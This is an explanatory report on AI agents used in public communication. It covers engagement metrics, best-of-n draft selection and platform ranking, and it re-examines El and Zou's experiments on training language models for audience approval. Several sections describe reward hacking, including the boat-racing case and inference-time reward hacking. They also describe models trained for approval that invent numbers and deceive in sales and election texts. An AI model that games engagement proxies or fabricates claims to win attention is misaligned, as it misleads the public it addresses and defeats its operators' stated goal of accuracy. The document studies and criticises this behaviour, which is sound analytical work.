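# AI agents in public communication: engagement targets, efficiency pressure and human oversight

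## What communication agents do and how their goals are set

A communication agent is an AI system that pursues a communication goal over several steps and can itself publish, reply or contact people. Organisations use such agents to follow the news, write messages and answer the public, often within minutes. Critics fear that an agent with a target for attention will sacrifice accuracy, fairness and candour to meet it. Others expect that value constraints (limits on how an agent may pursue its goal), human review and clear accountability can prevent this.

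A text generator such as a chatbot writes when a person asks it to, and its text reaches the public only if that person posts it. Fixed automation, such as a scheduler that puts out a post every Tuesday at 10 a.m., publishes unattended but only what someone planned beforehand (Rodrigue, 2026). An agent writes new text like a chatbot and acts unattended like a scheduler, but it also decides what to do next. In *What is a social media AI agent?*, Rodrigue, who writes for the social media software company Hootsuite, describes an agent asked to find small-scale influencers in a brand's field. It researches candidates, judges which ones fit, adds them to a shortlist and repeats the process a few months later.

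Most such agents consist of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and a program that calls the model repeatedly. The program gives the model a goal, the latest information and a list of tools, such as a search engine or a function that publishes a post. The model outputs the next action, and the program carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then chooses another action. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and colleagues, 2025) defines agents more generally, as systems that can perceive and act on an environment in a goal-directed and autonomous way. Autonomy comes in degrees, and according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, most agents are not fully autonomous.

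### Present uses

Media monitoring carries the least risk for the public, because the agent publishes nothing. According to Meltwater's *Small Team, Big Impact* (2026), the company's software scans more than 350,000 media sources, sorts coverage by sentiment (roughly, whether the tone is friendly or hostile) and flags unusual changes in what people write about a brand. A public relations (PR) team can then read a summary in the morning without having to search for the coverage first.

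Pitching means offering a story to a journalist. Muck Rack (2026), which sells software for this work, launched an agent in February that compares a draft pitch with journalists' recent coverage and suggests whom to add or drop. It can also build a list of up to 50 names, with a reason for each. It sends nothing without the user's approval. In the company's own 2026 report, only 12% of PR professionals said they used agents of any kind.

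On social media, an agent's replies can reach the public directly. Respondology's press release *97% of Brand Social Media Comments Go Unanswered* (2026) presents three agents that work through the comments under a brand's posts and advertisements. One answers praise, another looks for people who seem ready to buy and steers them towards a purchase, and the third tries to calm negative comments before they spread. The client decides whether to approve every reply or let routine ones go out automatically. A single person can build something similar. In *FridAI*, the notes to a podcast for entrepreneurs, Hamilton (2026) describes a "Reply Desk" that checks every hour for comments on his shows that deserve a reply, drafts one and learns from his edits.

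For crisis response, vendors and trade writers mostly recommend using agents for early warning. Meltwater lists crisis decisions among the tasks that people should keep, and the trade site Everything-PR describes agencies that use AI to detect irony, shifts in tone and emerging stories while people check facts and make the final decisions. This division is hard to maintain in practice because many crises begin as a run of complaints, and an agent that answers complaints automatically may have taken the organisation's first public position before anyone recognises the crisis. *Crisis-Bench* (2026) automates the whole response in a simulated corporate crisis. One agent selects the next event, a PR agent studies the public record and the company's private facts and then responds, and a separate agent scores the response.

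### The working cycle

In a hypothetical example of the cycle, a rail operator runs an agent on its social media account. During a disruption, the agent publicly answers 400 public messages a day. It drafts ten versions of each answer and posts the one with the highest predicted engagement. Engagement here means measured audience reactions such as clicks, shares, replies and time spent. The agent therefore produces 4,000 drafts a day, of which 3,600 are never published.

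Parts of this design already exist. Max Spielman, AI strategist at the PR agency Ruder Finn, wrote in May 2026 that his team had built a system of several agents that models audience reactions, tracks coverage and recommends "optimized outputs" in real time. He does not say what the outputs are optimised for, beyond alignment with the brand's goals.

The cycle begins with monitoring. The rail agent collects messages to the company, posts and news reports that mention it, and the company's own data on delays.

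Next the agent chooses which messages to answer. It needs a rule for prioritizing them because more may arrive than it can usefully handle. Respondology's software sorts comments into community, purchase intent, feedback, questions and support, which are categories for a business that sells things. A railway could prioritize stranded passengers or accounts with many followers. Vendors say little about this step in their material, though it determines who gets help.

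To draft an answer, the program gives the language model the passenger's message, the relevant facts and some instructions on tone, often with earlier replies as examples. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so ten identical requests produce ten different drafts. A second model then estimates how much engagement each draft would attract. Because this model was trained on past posts and the reactions to them, a draft's truth affects the estimate only to the extent that truth affects reactions.

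Software can check a draft by comparing its times and places with the delay data or by blocking certain phrases, and a person can check it by reading it. In the rail example, if drafts are checked before the selection, the agent picks the most engaging one that passed. If the check comes after the selection, the checker sees only the chosen draft and can't know that a duller, more careful version was available.

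The agent then publishes under the rail operator's name, and software counts the reactions over the following hours. Finally, the agent adjusts without retraining the language model, either by updating the engagement predictor with the new counts or by adding the best-scoring posts to the examples for the next draft. The source of the feedback strongly affects how the drafts change. Hamilton's Reply Desk learns from his edits, so each round should bring its drafts closer to what he would have written, whereas the rail agent's drafts move closer to whatever drew a reaction from the audience.

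### Where the goals come from

The rail agent's goals come from the training of the language model, the operator's instructions, the metric that the agent receives and the platform's ranking of posts. The operator, here the railway, is the person or organisation that deploys an agent and sets its goal, instructions and permissions. Different people control each of these four sources, and they may not agree.

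**Training.** The company that makes the language model shapes its conduct long before a railway buys access to it. In preference-based fine-tuning, as Gabriel and colleagues explain, developers collect feedback on which responses people prefer, and the model learns to favour behaviour that people consistently endorse. Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI reorganised its public description of this, the Model Spec, in October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists the five values that now head the document: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The developer's own interests also matter. When OpenAI explained the document in March 2026, one of the three goals it named was to maintain the company's "license to operate". OpenAI also concedes that its current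 models do not yet fully reflect the updated text, so a railway that builds on one cannot assume it will always be honest, even though the developer aims for honesty.

The operator tells the agent, usually in ordinary language, whom it represents, what tone to take, which subjects to avoid and what to achieve. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes the order of authority in OpenAI's Model Spec: OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users guide the model's work within both. Developers and users may explicitly ask the model to adopt a perspective, so ordinary advocacy for an organisation remains possible. However, the model should not infer such a preference merely from what it thinks a person wants to hear.

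An agent's instructions can be implicit in the examples it is trained on. Respondology trains its agents on a brand's past replies, and an agent trained this way can pick up habits that nobody chose. If a railway's staff tended not to mention passengers' right to compensation, the agent will probably leave it out too.

A goal such as "keep passengers well informed" is harder to measure than clicks. A proxy metric is a measurable quantity, such as engagement, that stands in for what the operator wants, such as an informed public. Communication teams have long used proxies. Meltwater recommends coverage volume, sentiment, share of voice (an organisation's share of all mentions in its field), reach and website activity. Several of these measure visibility, meaning how many people see a message or how often an organisation is mentioned. Muck Rack reports its pitching agent's results as email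 open and click rates. None of these metrics measures whether a message was accurate.

A press officer who reads such figures can discount them, but when an agent selects its posts by a figure, that figure becomes its goal in practice, whatever its written instructions contain. Gabriel and colleagues describe a well-known case in which an AI agent playing a boat-racing game found that it could score more by repeatedly crashing into objects that awarded points than by finishing the course. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for scoring well on a proxy metric in ways that defeat its purpose. The rail operator has made something similar possible by asking for accuracy in the instructions and then choosing among ten drafts on engagement alone.

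**The platform's ranking.** How many people see a post depends largely on a system that the operator neither owns nor sets. X, formerly Twitter, published the formula behind its main feed in 2023, which the Knight First Amendment Institute described as a first for a major social media platform. For each viewer and each post, a model predicts the probability of every kind of reaction. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

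*S* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ

Here *p* is the predicted probability of a reaction, *w* is the reaction's weight and *S* is the score the system uses to rank the post. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give the 2023 weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. In the weights that X published in August 2026, the figure for a reply is lower, at 5.0. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the newer code, points out that the weights apply to predicted probabilities and not to counts, so one actual reply is not worth ten actual likes.

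Suppose the rail agent has two drafts left, a plain apology and a joke about the signalling contractor. The apology would get many likes but few replies, while the joke would get fewer likes but more replies. The scores below use invented probabilities and count only likes and replies.

| Draft | Probability of a like | Probability of a reply | Score with 2023 weights | Score with 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
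| Apology | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.235 | 0.150 |
| Joke | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.300 | 0.130 |

The joke scores higher under the older weights and the apology under the newer ones, though nothing has changed at the railway. An agent that learns from reactions will tend to adapt to the new weights, because posts that reach more people get more reactions. Other settings also affect what it learns. In the newer code, X multiplies the score of a reply by 0.75 even when the viewer follows its author, but doesn't apply this reduction to an original post from the same account. Other things being equal, an agent that seeks reach would do better by posting announcements than by answering individual passengers.

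Operators can see only part of how platforms rank posts. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced X's 2025 code backwards from the finished feed and found 13 points where it depends on models, services, lists or settings that X had not released. The components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. X has since released more, including the 2026 weights, but not the systems that use its language model Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules (Kumari, *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*). Most other platforms keep their ranking designs confidential.

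### Where people come in

A review point is a defined moment when a person must or may approve, change or stop an agent's action. In its governance framework for AI agents, launched in January 2026, Singapore's government asks organisations to define "significant checkpoints" that require human approval, according to FutureCIO.

With a human in the loop, a person approves an action before it happens. Muck Rack's pitching agent works this way, and so does Respondology's product if the client chooses to approve every reply. With a human on the loop, the agent acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene. The software company Red Hat says this oversight typically happens through alerts or dashboards.

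Many real arrangements fall between the two. Feng and colleagues, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), sort agents into five levels by the user's role. At level four the user is an "approver", whom the agent consults only when it fails, meets a high-risk situation or needs permission for a consequential action. At level five the user is an "observer" with activity logs and an emergency off switch, which is less than most people would mean by supervision.

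The number of messages pushes the rail operator towards lighter oversight. At one minute each, checking 400 answers takes one employee six hours and forty minutes, most of a working day, and reading all 4,000 drafts would take ten times as long. If staff monitor published posts instead of approving them first, the railway saves that time but finds mistakes after passengers have read them.

How much this matters depends on what the agent is doing. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes who must approve an action from whether anyone can undo it, which depends on the action itself. Staff can easily correct an internal summary of press coverage. They can also delete a post that gives the wrong departure time, but they cannot reach everyone who has already acted on it.

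## Theory: why an engagement target can work against honesty

The rail operator asks its agent for accuracy but selects among the drafts by engagement. Economists studied such mismatches long before language models. More recently, computer scientists have worked out what happens when software picks the best of many outputs by an imperfect score. Other arguments concern rival organisations and the pressure to answer quickly. All these arguments depend on assumptions about audiences, rivals and costs, some of which may not hold for a railway.

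### When the measure becomes the target

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Most people know Goodhart's law in the later wording of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Taken literally, this is too strong, since many organisations use measures as targets without serious trouble. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) treats the problem as one of degree, in which a metric that can improve a system becomes useless or harmful when people optimise it too far.

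El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from a simple equation:

*M* = *G* + *ξ*

In the rail example, *G* is how well a draft informs the passenger and *M* is its engagement. The discrepancy *ξ* covers everything that draws reactions without informing anyone, such as a joke or an overconfident promise. A draft can reach the top of the ranking through a high *G* or a high *ξ*, and which matters more depends on how extreme the discrepancies get. If they follow a bell curve, the link between engagement and information weakens only slowly as selection becomes stricter. If a few discrepancies are enormous, the drafts that have them dominate the top of the ranking, and beyond some point drafts with higher engagement inform passengers less well.

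For this second kind of discrepancy, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough limit on how selective it is safe to be. Even when the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is 14%. By the same formula, safely choosing one draft in ten would require a correlation of about 0.995. This case plausibly includes social media posts, because a few of them get most of the attention.

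These limits assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, but an overstatement may draw reactions because it exaggerates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that such dependence can make the damage far worse, though it doesn't have to. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), which drops the independence assumption, includes a "no Goodhart" case in which the measure stays informative however hard one optimises it. Goodhart's law is therefore a reason to check how an engagement target affects an agent's messages, but not proof that they will get worse.

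### Picking the best of ten

Suppose that one of the rail agent's drafts in ten overstates, for instance by promising normal service within the hour when the control room only hopes for it. Suppose also that an overstated draft always scores higher than an honest one. The agent then publishes an overstatement whenever at least one of the ten drafts contains one. All ten are honest with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the share of published answers that overstate is

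1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

That is about 260 of 400 answers a day. If the agent wrote only one draft each time and posted it, there would be 40. The language model is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from selecting among drafts.

If a filter removes 80% of overstated drafts before the selection, each draft has a 2% chance of being overstated and getting through. The share of overstated answers then falls sharply, to 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%, or about 73 a day. That is still worse than the 10% from writing one draft with no filter. To get back to 10%, the filter would have to catch nearly 90% of overstated drafts.

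All these numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that overstated drafts always get more engagement than accurate ones. The table below leaves out the filter, holds the share of overstated drafts at one in ten, and varies only how much engagement overstatement adds.

| Chance that an overstated draft comes top | Published answers that overstate |
|---|---|
| Same as for an honest draft | 10% |
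| Twice that of an honest draft | 17% |
| Five times that of an honest draft | 30% |
| Always beats honest drafts | 65% |

If honest drafts always scored higher, the engagement score would work as an accuracy check. The agent would overstate only when all ten drafts overstated, which would almost never happen.

The calculation also treats the ten drafts as independent, but they share a model, a prompt and a set of facts, so they will often make the same mistakes. If either all ten drafts of each message overstated or none did, selection would make no difference. However, an agent that reuses its best-scoring posts as examples could raise the share of overstated drafts over time. If that share reached two in ten, the 65% would become 89%.

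Computer scientists call this procedure best-of-*n* sampling. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, the true quality of the chosen output rises steadily, falls steadily or changes direction exactly once as *n* grows. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), quality in experiments has commonly risen at first and then fallen.

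Khalaf and colleagues compare the fall to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the draft with the highest predicted score is likely to be one that the predictor overrates. Even a perfect forecast would measure only engagement.

One remedy is to select less aggressively, by writing fewer drafts or by sometimes choosing one that doesn't have the top score. Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the best number of drafts requires examples scored on the true goal as well as on the proxy. The railway would have to pay someone to judge the accuracy of a sample of drafts, which is work it avoids by using an engagement score. Combining several scoring models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it, as *From Curiosity to Caution* notes.

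### Rewarding only what can be measured

An older economics paper, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), examines how a worker divides effort among several duties when the employer can measure only some of them. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and written expression.

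Their starkest result concerns a builder who renovates a home. He divides his time between work that the client can't measure, such as attention to detail, and work that the client can measure, such as finishing on time. If he spends no time on the unmeasured work, the job is worth nothing to the client. If the client adds a bonus for punctuality, only the measured work earns the builder extra money, so he puts all his time into it and the value of the job falls to zero. If the client pays a fixed fee instead, he has no reason to prefer either kind of work and will divide his time as the client asks. The client therefore does best to offer no bonus for punctuality, even though punctuality is valuable.

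This proof assumes that an hour of either kind of work takes the builder the same effort. If doing more of either kind makes the other easier, a bonus for the measured work becomes more attractive.

The argument applies to the rail agent only by analogy, because a language model doesn't get tired. Each passenger gets only one reply, so a draft chosen for engagement replaces one that might have been more accurate. The equivalent of paying the builder a fixed fee is having the agent follow its instructions without selecting drafts for engagement. The builder does good work for a fixed fee only because he is willing to work up to a point without a bonus. Similarly, whether the agent did good work would depend on how its developer had trained it.

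Holmstrom and Milgrom also discuss remedies other than pay. Employers can restrict what workers do where performance is hard to measure, which is a general argument for value constraints. They can also give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A railway, for example, could use an engagement score for an agent that promotes weekend fares but not for a separate agent that answers stranded passengers.

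### Competition for attention

Suppose the railway competes for attention with a coach company, and each can describe its service honestly or exaggerate. The payoffs below are invented, and each pair lists the railway's payoff first.

| | Coach company is honest | Coach company exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Railway is honest** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Railway exaggerates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The railway gains a point by exaggerating, whatever the coach company does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the coach company is honest, and 2 instead of 1 if the coach company exaggerates. The coach company is in the same position, so both exaggerate and get 2 each, although they would have had 3 each by staying honest. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Two agents that learn from audience reactions could reach this outcome without anyone at either company deciding to mislead the public.

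The usual reply is that companies compete more than once and have a future to lose. Suppose each company stays honest until it sees the other exaggerate, and from then on always exaggerates. Let *δ* be the weight of the next round relative to the present one. Permanent honesty is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), while exaggerating now is worth 4 at once and 2 in every later round. Honesty is at least as good when

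3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 4 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*)

which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 0.5. An exaggeration gains one point today and loses one point in each later round, and at a weight of 0.5 those later losses add up to exactly one point.

For this to work, the companies must not know which round will be the last. In a known final round neither has anything to lose by exaggerating, so a promise of honesty in that round is not credible, and the same reasoning then applies to the round before it. The Hamilton College course notes *Game Theory* explain that the problem disappears when the game may always continue. This condition fits a railway that can expect to compete for decades better than an election campaign with a known end date.

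The other company must also notice the exaggeration. If it notices only one exaggeration in four, the required weight rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Even under good conditions, repetition makes honesty possible but does not guarantee it. If both companies have exaggerated from the start, either one would lose a point by stopping alone.

A study in *Science Advances* modelled news sources that can use misinformation to gain attention now, but with long-term damage. It found that an "arms race" can emerge, in which one source's misinformation forces the other to spread it too, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A study analyses how competition between media outlets can lead them to spread misinformation* (2025).

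The payoffs in the table cover only the two companies. They leave out the harm to a passenger who misses a job interview because of a confident wrong answer. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found that training models for audience approval made them more deceptive or harmful in most of their tests. They argue that the public typically bears the harm from deception and disinformation. The organisation responsible may have to answer for it only if it is legally liable. El and Zou warn that competition could therefore become a "race to the bottom".

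Externalities also weaken the argument that repeated dealings keep the two companies honest. In that argument, each company stays honest because it would get 2 instead of 3 once both exaggerate. The payoff is lower because the companies themselves are assumed to lose something, such as their customers' trust. If the public bears more of the damage, the payoff from mutual exaggeration moves closer to 3 and the companies have less reason to avoid it. At 2.5, they stay honest only if they give the future a weight of at least two thirds, and at 3 no weight below 1 is enough. Penalties have the opposite effect. If fines or damages took more than one point on average from a company for each exaggeration, honesty would be the better choice even in a single round.

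Competition can also improve accuracy, depending on what audiences want and can see. *Competition and Truth in the Market for News* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2008) argues that competition is good at limiting distortions that originate with news providers, but finds that it may or may not help when consumers want biased news. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) is more pessimistic about topics on which readers share beliefs that they like to see confirmed. In its model, competition then lowers prices but doesn't produce accuracy.

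*Reducing misinformation on social media* (Rentschler and Samad, 2026) tested a favourable case in a laboratory with 201 students. A sender chose how accurate a message would be, from 50% to 100%, and paid more for higher accuracy. A receiver saw the message and its accuracy and decided whether to affirm it, much as people decide whether to share a news story. The sender earned $10 if the receiver affirmed the message, whether or not it was true. The receiver earned $10 for affirming a true message and lost $10 for affirming a false one.

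Lone senders chose an average accuracy of 74.3%, and a fact-checking process that caught a quarter of false messages didn't significantly change that. When two senders competed for the same receiver, the average rose to 81.1%, even though senders earned money only for engagement. But the receivers lost money if they chose badly, and they knew how accurate each message was likely to be. A passenger comparing two confident posts doesn't have that information.

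### Speed

A quick answer reaches people while they are still looking for one, but checking it takes time. In *The newsroom dilemma*, Pant and Trombetta (2025) recount how Bloomberg wrongly reported in 2008 that United Airlines was filing for bankruptcy. The airline's share price fell by 75% before Bloomberg issued a correction.

*Competition and Errors in Breaking News* (Shahanaghi, 2021) models news firms that gain from being first and from being credible, and that can publish a story without evidence. Consumers can't tell when a report lacks evidence, so a firm with an established reputation is tempted to publish such reports even when it has no rivals. Firms with competitors also rush because they fear losing the story, and one firm's report can set off a wave of unsupported reports from others. Firms that take their time become more credible, which partly corrects the problem.

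Pant and Trombetta find that competition can also make news outlets more careful. In their model, the audience sees who published first and treats a later report as a sign that the outlet can investigate. Competition therefore leads to more research when being first is worth little, but outlets rush when it is worth a lot. A train disruption resembles the case where outlets rush, because an answer about a cancelled departure is useless an hour later.

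They also find that better initial information can leave the audience worse off. If first reports are usually right, a correct report is weaker evidence of an outlet's diligence, so careful research does less for its reputation. Language models may have a similar effect on public communication, because they make a quick answer sound better without shortening the phone call needed to confirm it.

Harm to the public also matters. Suppose that answering at once is worth one point to the railway, that 5% of unchecked answers are wrong, and that the railway loses 10 points for each wrong answer. The expected loss per unchecked answer is half a point, so the railway gains by skipping the check. If passengers also lose 30 points for each wrong answer, the total expected loss is two points, and the railway and its passengers together would be better off if the railway checked first.

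Speed and accuracy hardly conflict for facts that software can check almost instantly, such as departure times. Finding out when a damaged line will reopen may take a phone call, but the agent can still reply at once that the railway doesn't know yet. That reply would be fast and honest, though an engagement predictor might well score a confident guess higher.

### What the models leave open

Honest messages may also win attention. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can attract engagement through good content or through tricks such as sensational headlines. Tricks attract engagement with less effort, but people won't consume content that isn't worth their time. A creator who uses more tricks must therefore also offer more quality to keep an audience, so the two tend to rise together.

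They looked for this pattern in a survey in which 1,730 people rated tweets from their own feeds. Angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the feeds that Twitter ranked for engagement. This is weak support, because likes are a doubtful measure of quality and anger is only one kind of trick.

Immorlica and colleagues also show that a platform that ranks by engagement can get less engagement than one that ranks by quality, because creators adapt to the ranking. Ranking by engagement can even leave users worse off than random recommendations would. These results concern platforms, which can change what every creator has reason to post. A single railway can't do this, so it can't conclude that selecting for accuracy would also bring it the most attention.

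The size of the effect is just as uncertain. In the best-of-ten example, the share of published answers that overstate ranges from almost zero to 65%, depending on how overstated drafts score against honest ones. That difference in scores probably varies with the audience, the subject and the platform's ranking weights. To measure the effect, researchers have to count the false or exaggerated claims in models' writing with and without an engagement target.

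## Experiments that reward models for audience approval

El and Zou trained two language models to win the approval of a simulated audience, and measured how often the models' texts contained certain kinds of false or harmful content before and after this training. They released the paper, *Moloch's Bargain*, in October 2025 and presented it at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in 2026. Their most striking result is that a 7.5% gain in engagement on social media came with 188.6% more disinformation. That figure describes only one of the two models, whose share of posts with invented numbers rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. The other model's share fell.

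### Training on an audience's choices

Models wrote short persuasive texts from source documents in three tasks: sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronic goods, campaign speeches from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from CNN and Daily Mail articles. Each task had 1,024 documents for training and another 1,024 for testing. The instructions required accuracy as well as success. For example, the social media model had to write a post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts".

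GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated an audience of 20 personas. Each persona read two competing texts, wrote down its thoughts and chose one. The two sample personas that El and Zou print are film characters, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. In the social media experiment, the personas saw the two posts but not the news article, so they were unlikely to notice invented details.

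The trained models were Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each has about 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and is far smaller than the leading commercial models. A training run took an hour or two on a single graphics processor, so an ordinary company could afford one.

El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two drafts for each document, the audience votes, and the model then trains on the winner. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which here is

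*L*(RFT) = −E[log *π*(*w* | *a*)]

where *a* is the source document, *w* is the winning draft and *π*(*w* | *a*) is the probability that the model would write that draft from that document. E stands for the average over the training data. The less probable the winning draft, the larger the loss, so training makes the model more likely to write as the winners did. The rail agent selects among ten drafts every time it answers. Rejection fine-tuning selects between two during training and makes the result permanent, so the trained model tends to write in the winning style at the first attempt.

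The other method, text feedback, also uses what the personas wrote about the drafts:

*L*(TFB) = *L*(RFT) − *λ* E[log *π*(*t*₁ | *a*, *m*₁, *m*₂) + … + log *π*(*t*₂₀ | *a*, *m*₁, *m*₂)]

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two drafts, *t*₁ to *t*₂₀ are the thoughts of the 20 personas, and *λ*, which El and Zou set to 1, is the weight of the added part. The model has to imitate the winning draft and also predict each persona's thoughts. Unlike a vote, these thoughts can show which part of a draft worked. Neither formula contains a term for accuracy. The instructions still included the request to stay faithful, but the training did not reward the model for following it.

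The experiments measured harm by asking GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, a yes-or-no question about each text. For disinformation, the question was whether the text contained numbers or other quantitative claims missing from the source. Fabrication includes any factual claim that the material given to the agent does not support, so this question covers only a narrow form of it. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and a trained model's post gave the number as 80. The check would have missed an invented quotation that contained no number, and it would have flagged a new number even if it was harmless.

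The other questions covered deceptive selling, encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts, and populist phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken". Populist language is a debatable measure of harm because a candidate can use it without saying anything false.

### The size of the gains and harms

The "7.5% more engagement" is what El and Zou call an excess win rate. Each persona had to choose between a post by the trained Qwen model and one by the untrained version, and the trained model's posts won 57.5% of the time, 7.5 percentage points above an even split. In a real feed most people scroll past both posts, so the figure doesn't measure how many more likes an account would get. The "sales" figure has the same limitation because each simulated customer had to buy something. The wording is closer to literal for the election task, where the result resembles a vote share in a two-candidate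 race.

The abstract also gives the gain in percentage points but the harm as a relative change, which makes the contrast look larger. Qwen's win rate rose by 7.5 percentage points, and its rate of posts with invented numbers rose by 3.1 points. The number of such posts increased from about 17 to about 49 of the 1,024 test posts.

The table below gives the share of texts that GPT-4o flagged, with the change relative to the untrained model in brackets.

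| Harm | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive selling | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
| Deceptive selling | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Election disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
| Election disinformation | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Populist language | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
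| Populist language | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Social media disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| Social media disinformation | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |
| Unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| Unsafe encouragement | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |

Harm rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons, mostly by less than two percentage points. Both exceptions were in Llama's social media posts. Before training, Llama invented numbers almost five times as often as Qwen. Training made its posts more popular, by 2.8 points with rejection fine-tuning and 2.4 with text feedback, and also more accurate by this measure. So training for approval doesn't always make a model fabricate more. After text feedback, the two models invented numbers at fairly similar rates. The training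 may have moved both towards the amount of numerical detail that this audience liked, but El and Zou did not test that explanation.

Two of the abstract's three main claims combine results from different training runs.

| Claim in the abstract | Source of the gain | Source of the harm | Harm in the run that produced the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3% more sales, 14.0% more deceptive marketing | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback | 5.7% |
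| 4.9% more votes, 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populism | Llama, text feedback | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 26.2% disinformation, 8.5% populism |
| 7.5% more engagement, 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more harmful encouragement | Qwen, text feedback | Qwen, text feedback | As stated |

When the figures are matched correctly, the sales claim is weaker, and in the election claim the disinformation figure is higher and the populism figure is lower. The general pattern still holds, but the published sales and election pairs are not a reliable guide to how much harm accompanied a particular gain. El and Zou left the pairs uncorrected in the abstract on the ICML website.

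A commenter on the linguistics blog Language Log complained of "spurious precision" in El and Zou's abstract soon after its release. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, for example, means about 27 flagged sales pitches instead of 23. GPT-4o judged the pitches three times, and in two of those rounds it flagged 2.54% for both the trained and the untrained model, so the whole increase comes from the other round.

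### How far the result holds

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, whose profiles listed age, sex, education, income and urban or rural home but no life story. The trained models again won more often. The harms rose less consistently, in only 13 of 20 comparisons. Deceptive selling and populist language increased for both models under both methods. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Qwen's social media disinformation rose by 77.4% with text feedback but fell by 11.9% with rejection fine-tuning.

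This repetition also shows how much the measurements vary by chance. The untrained Qwen model had a disinformation rate of 1.66% in the first experiment and 2.70% in the second. Its instructions didn't mention the audience, so the gap probably comes from randomness in its drafts. El and Zou's margins of error don't include this variation, because they cover only disagreement between GPT-4o's three rounds of judging. After text feedback, Qwen reached 4.79% in both experiments. Averaging the two untrained results gives a rise from about 2.2% to 4.8%, or roughly 120%. That is still a large increase, and it is the strongest evidence in the study that rewarding approval can produce fabrication.

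The abstract's other harms are less certain. With 1,024 texts per model, chance can easily move a rate of around 6% by a percentage point. In a rough calculation that treats the texts as independent, Qwen's social media result is the only one of the abstract's five harms that is clearly beyond chance. The steady rise in populist language across both models, methods and audiences is more convincing than any one of those figures.

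El and Zou also did not report a control model trained on randomly chosen drafts, so it is hard to separate the effect of the audience's preferences from the effect of further training in general. They don't show whether the audience preferred posts with invented numbers to posts without them. The audience may have liked a vivid, specific style, and the false details may have been a side effect. If so, a railway could ask for a vivid style and check the numbers separately.

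Gains and harms reportedly rose together in eight of ten cases, but each of those correlations can be based on at most three data points: the untrained model and its two trained versions.

Another limit is GPT-4o's reliability as a judge. El and Zou compared 100 of its answers with human labels, 20 for each question. The human and the model agreed on 18 of 20 for every question except the one on unsafe encouragement, where they agreed on 16. Twenty examples are too few to show how often GPT-4o wrongly flags a text. When the true rate may be 1% or 2%, even a few wrongly flagged texts per hundred would outnumber the real cases.

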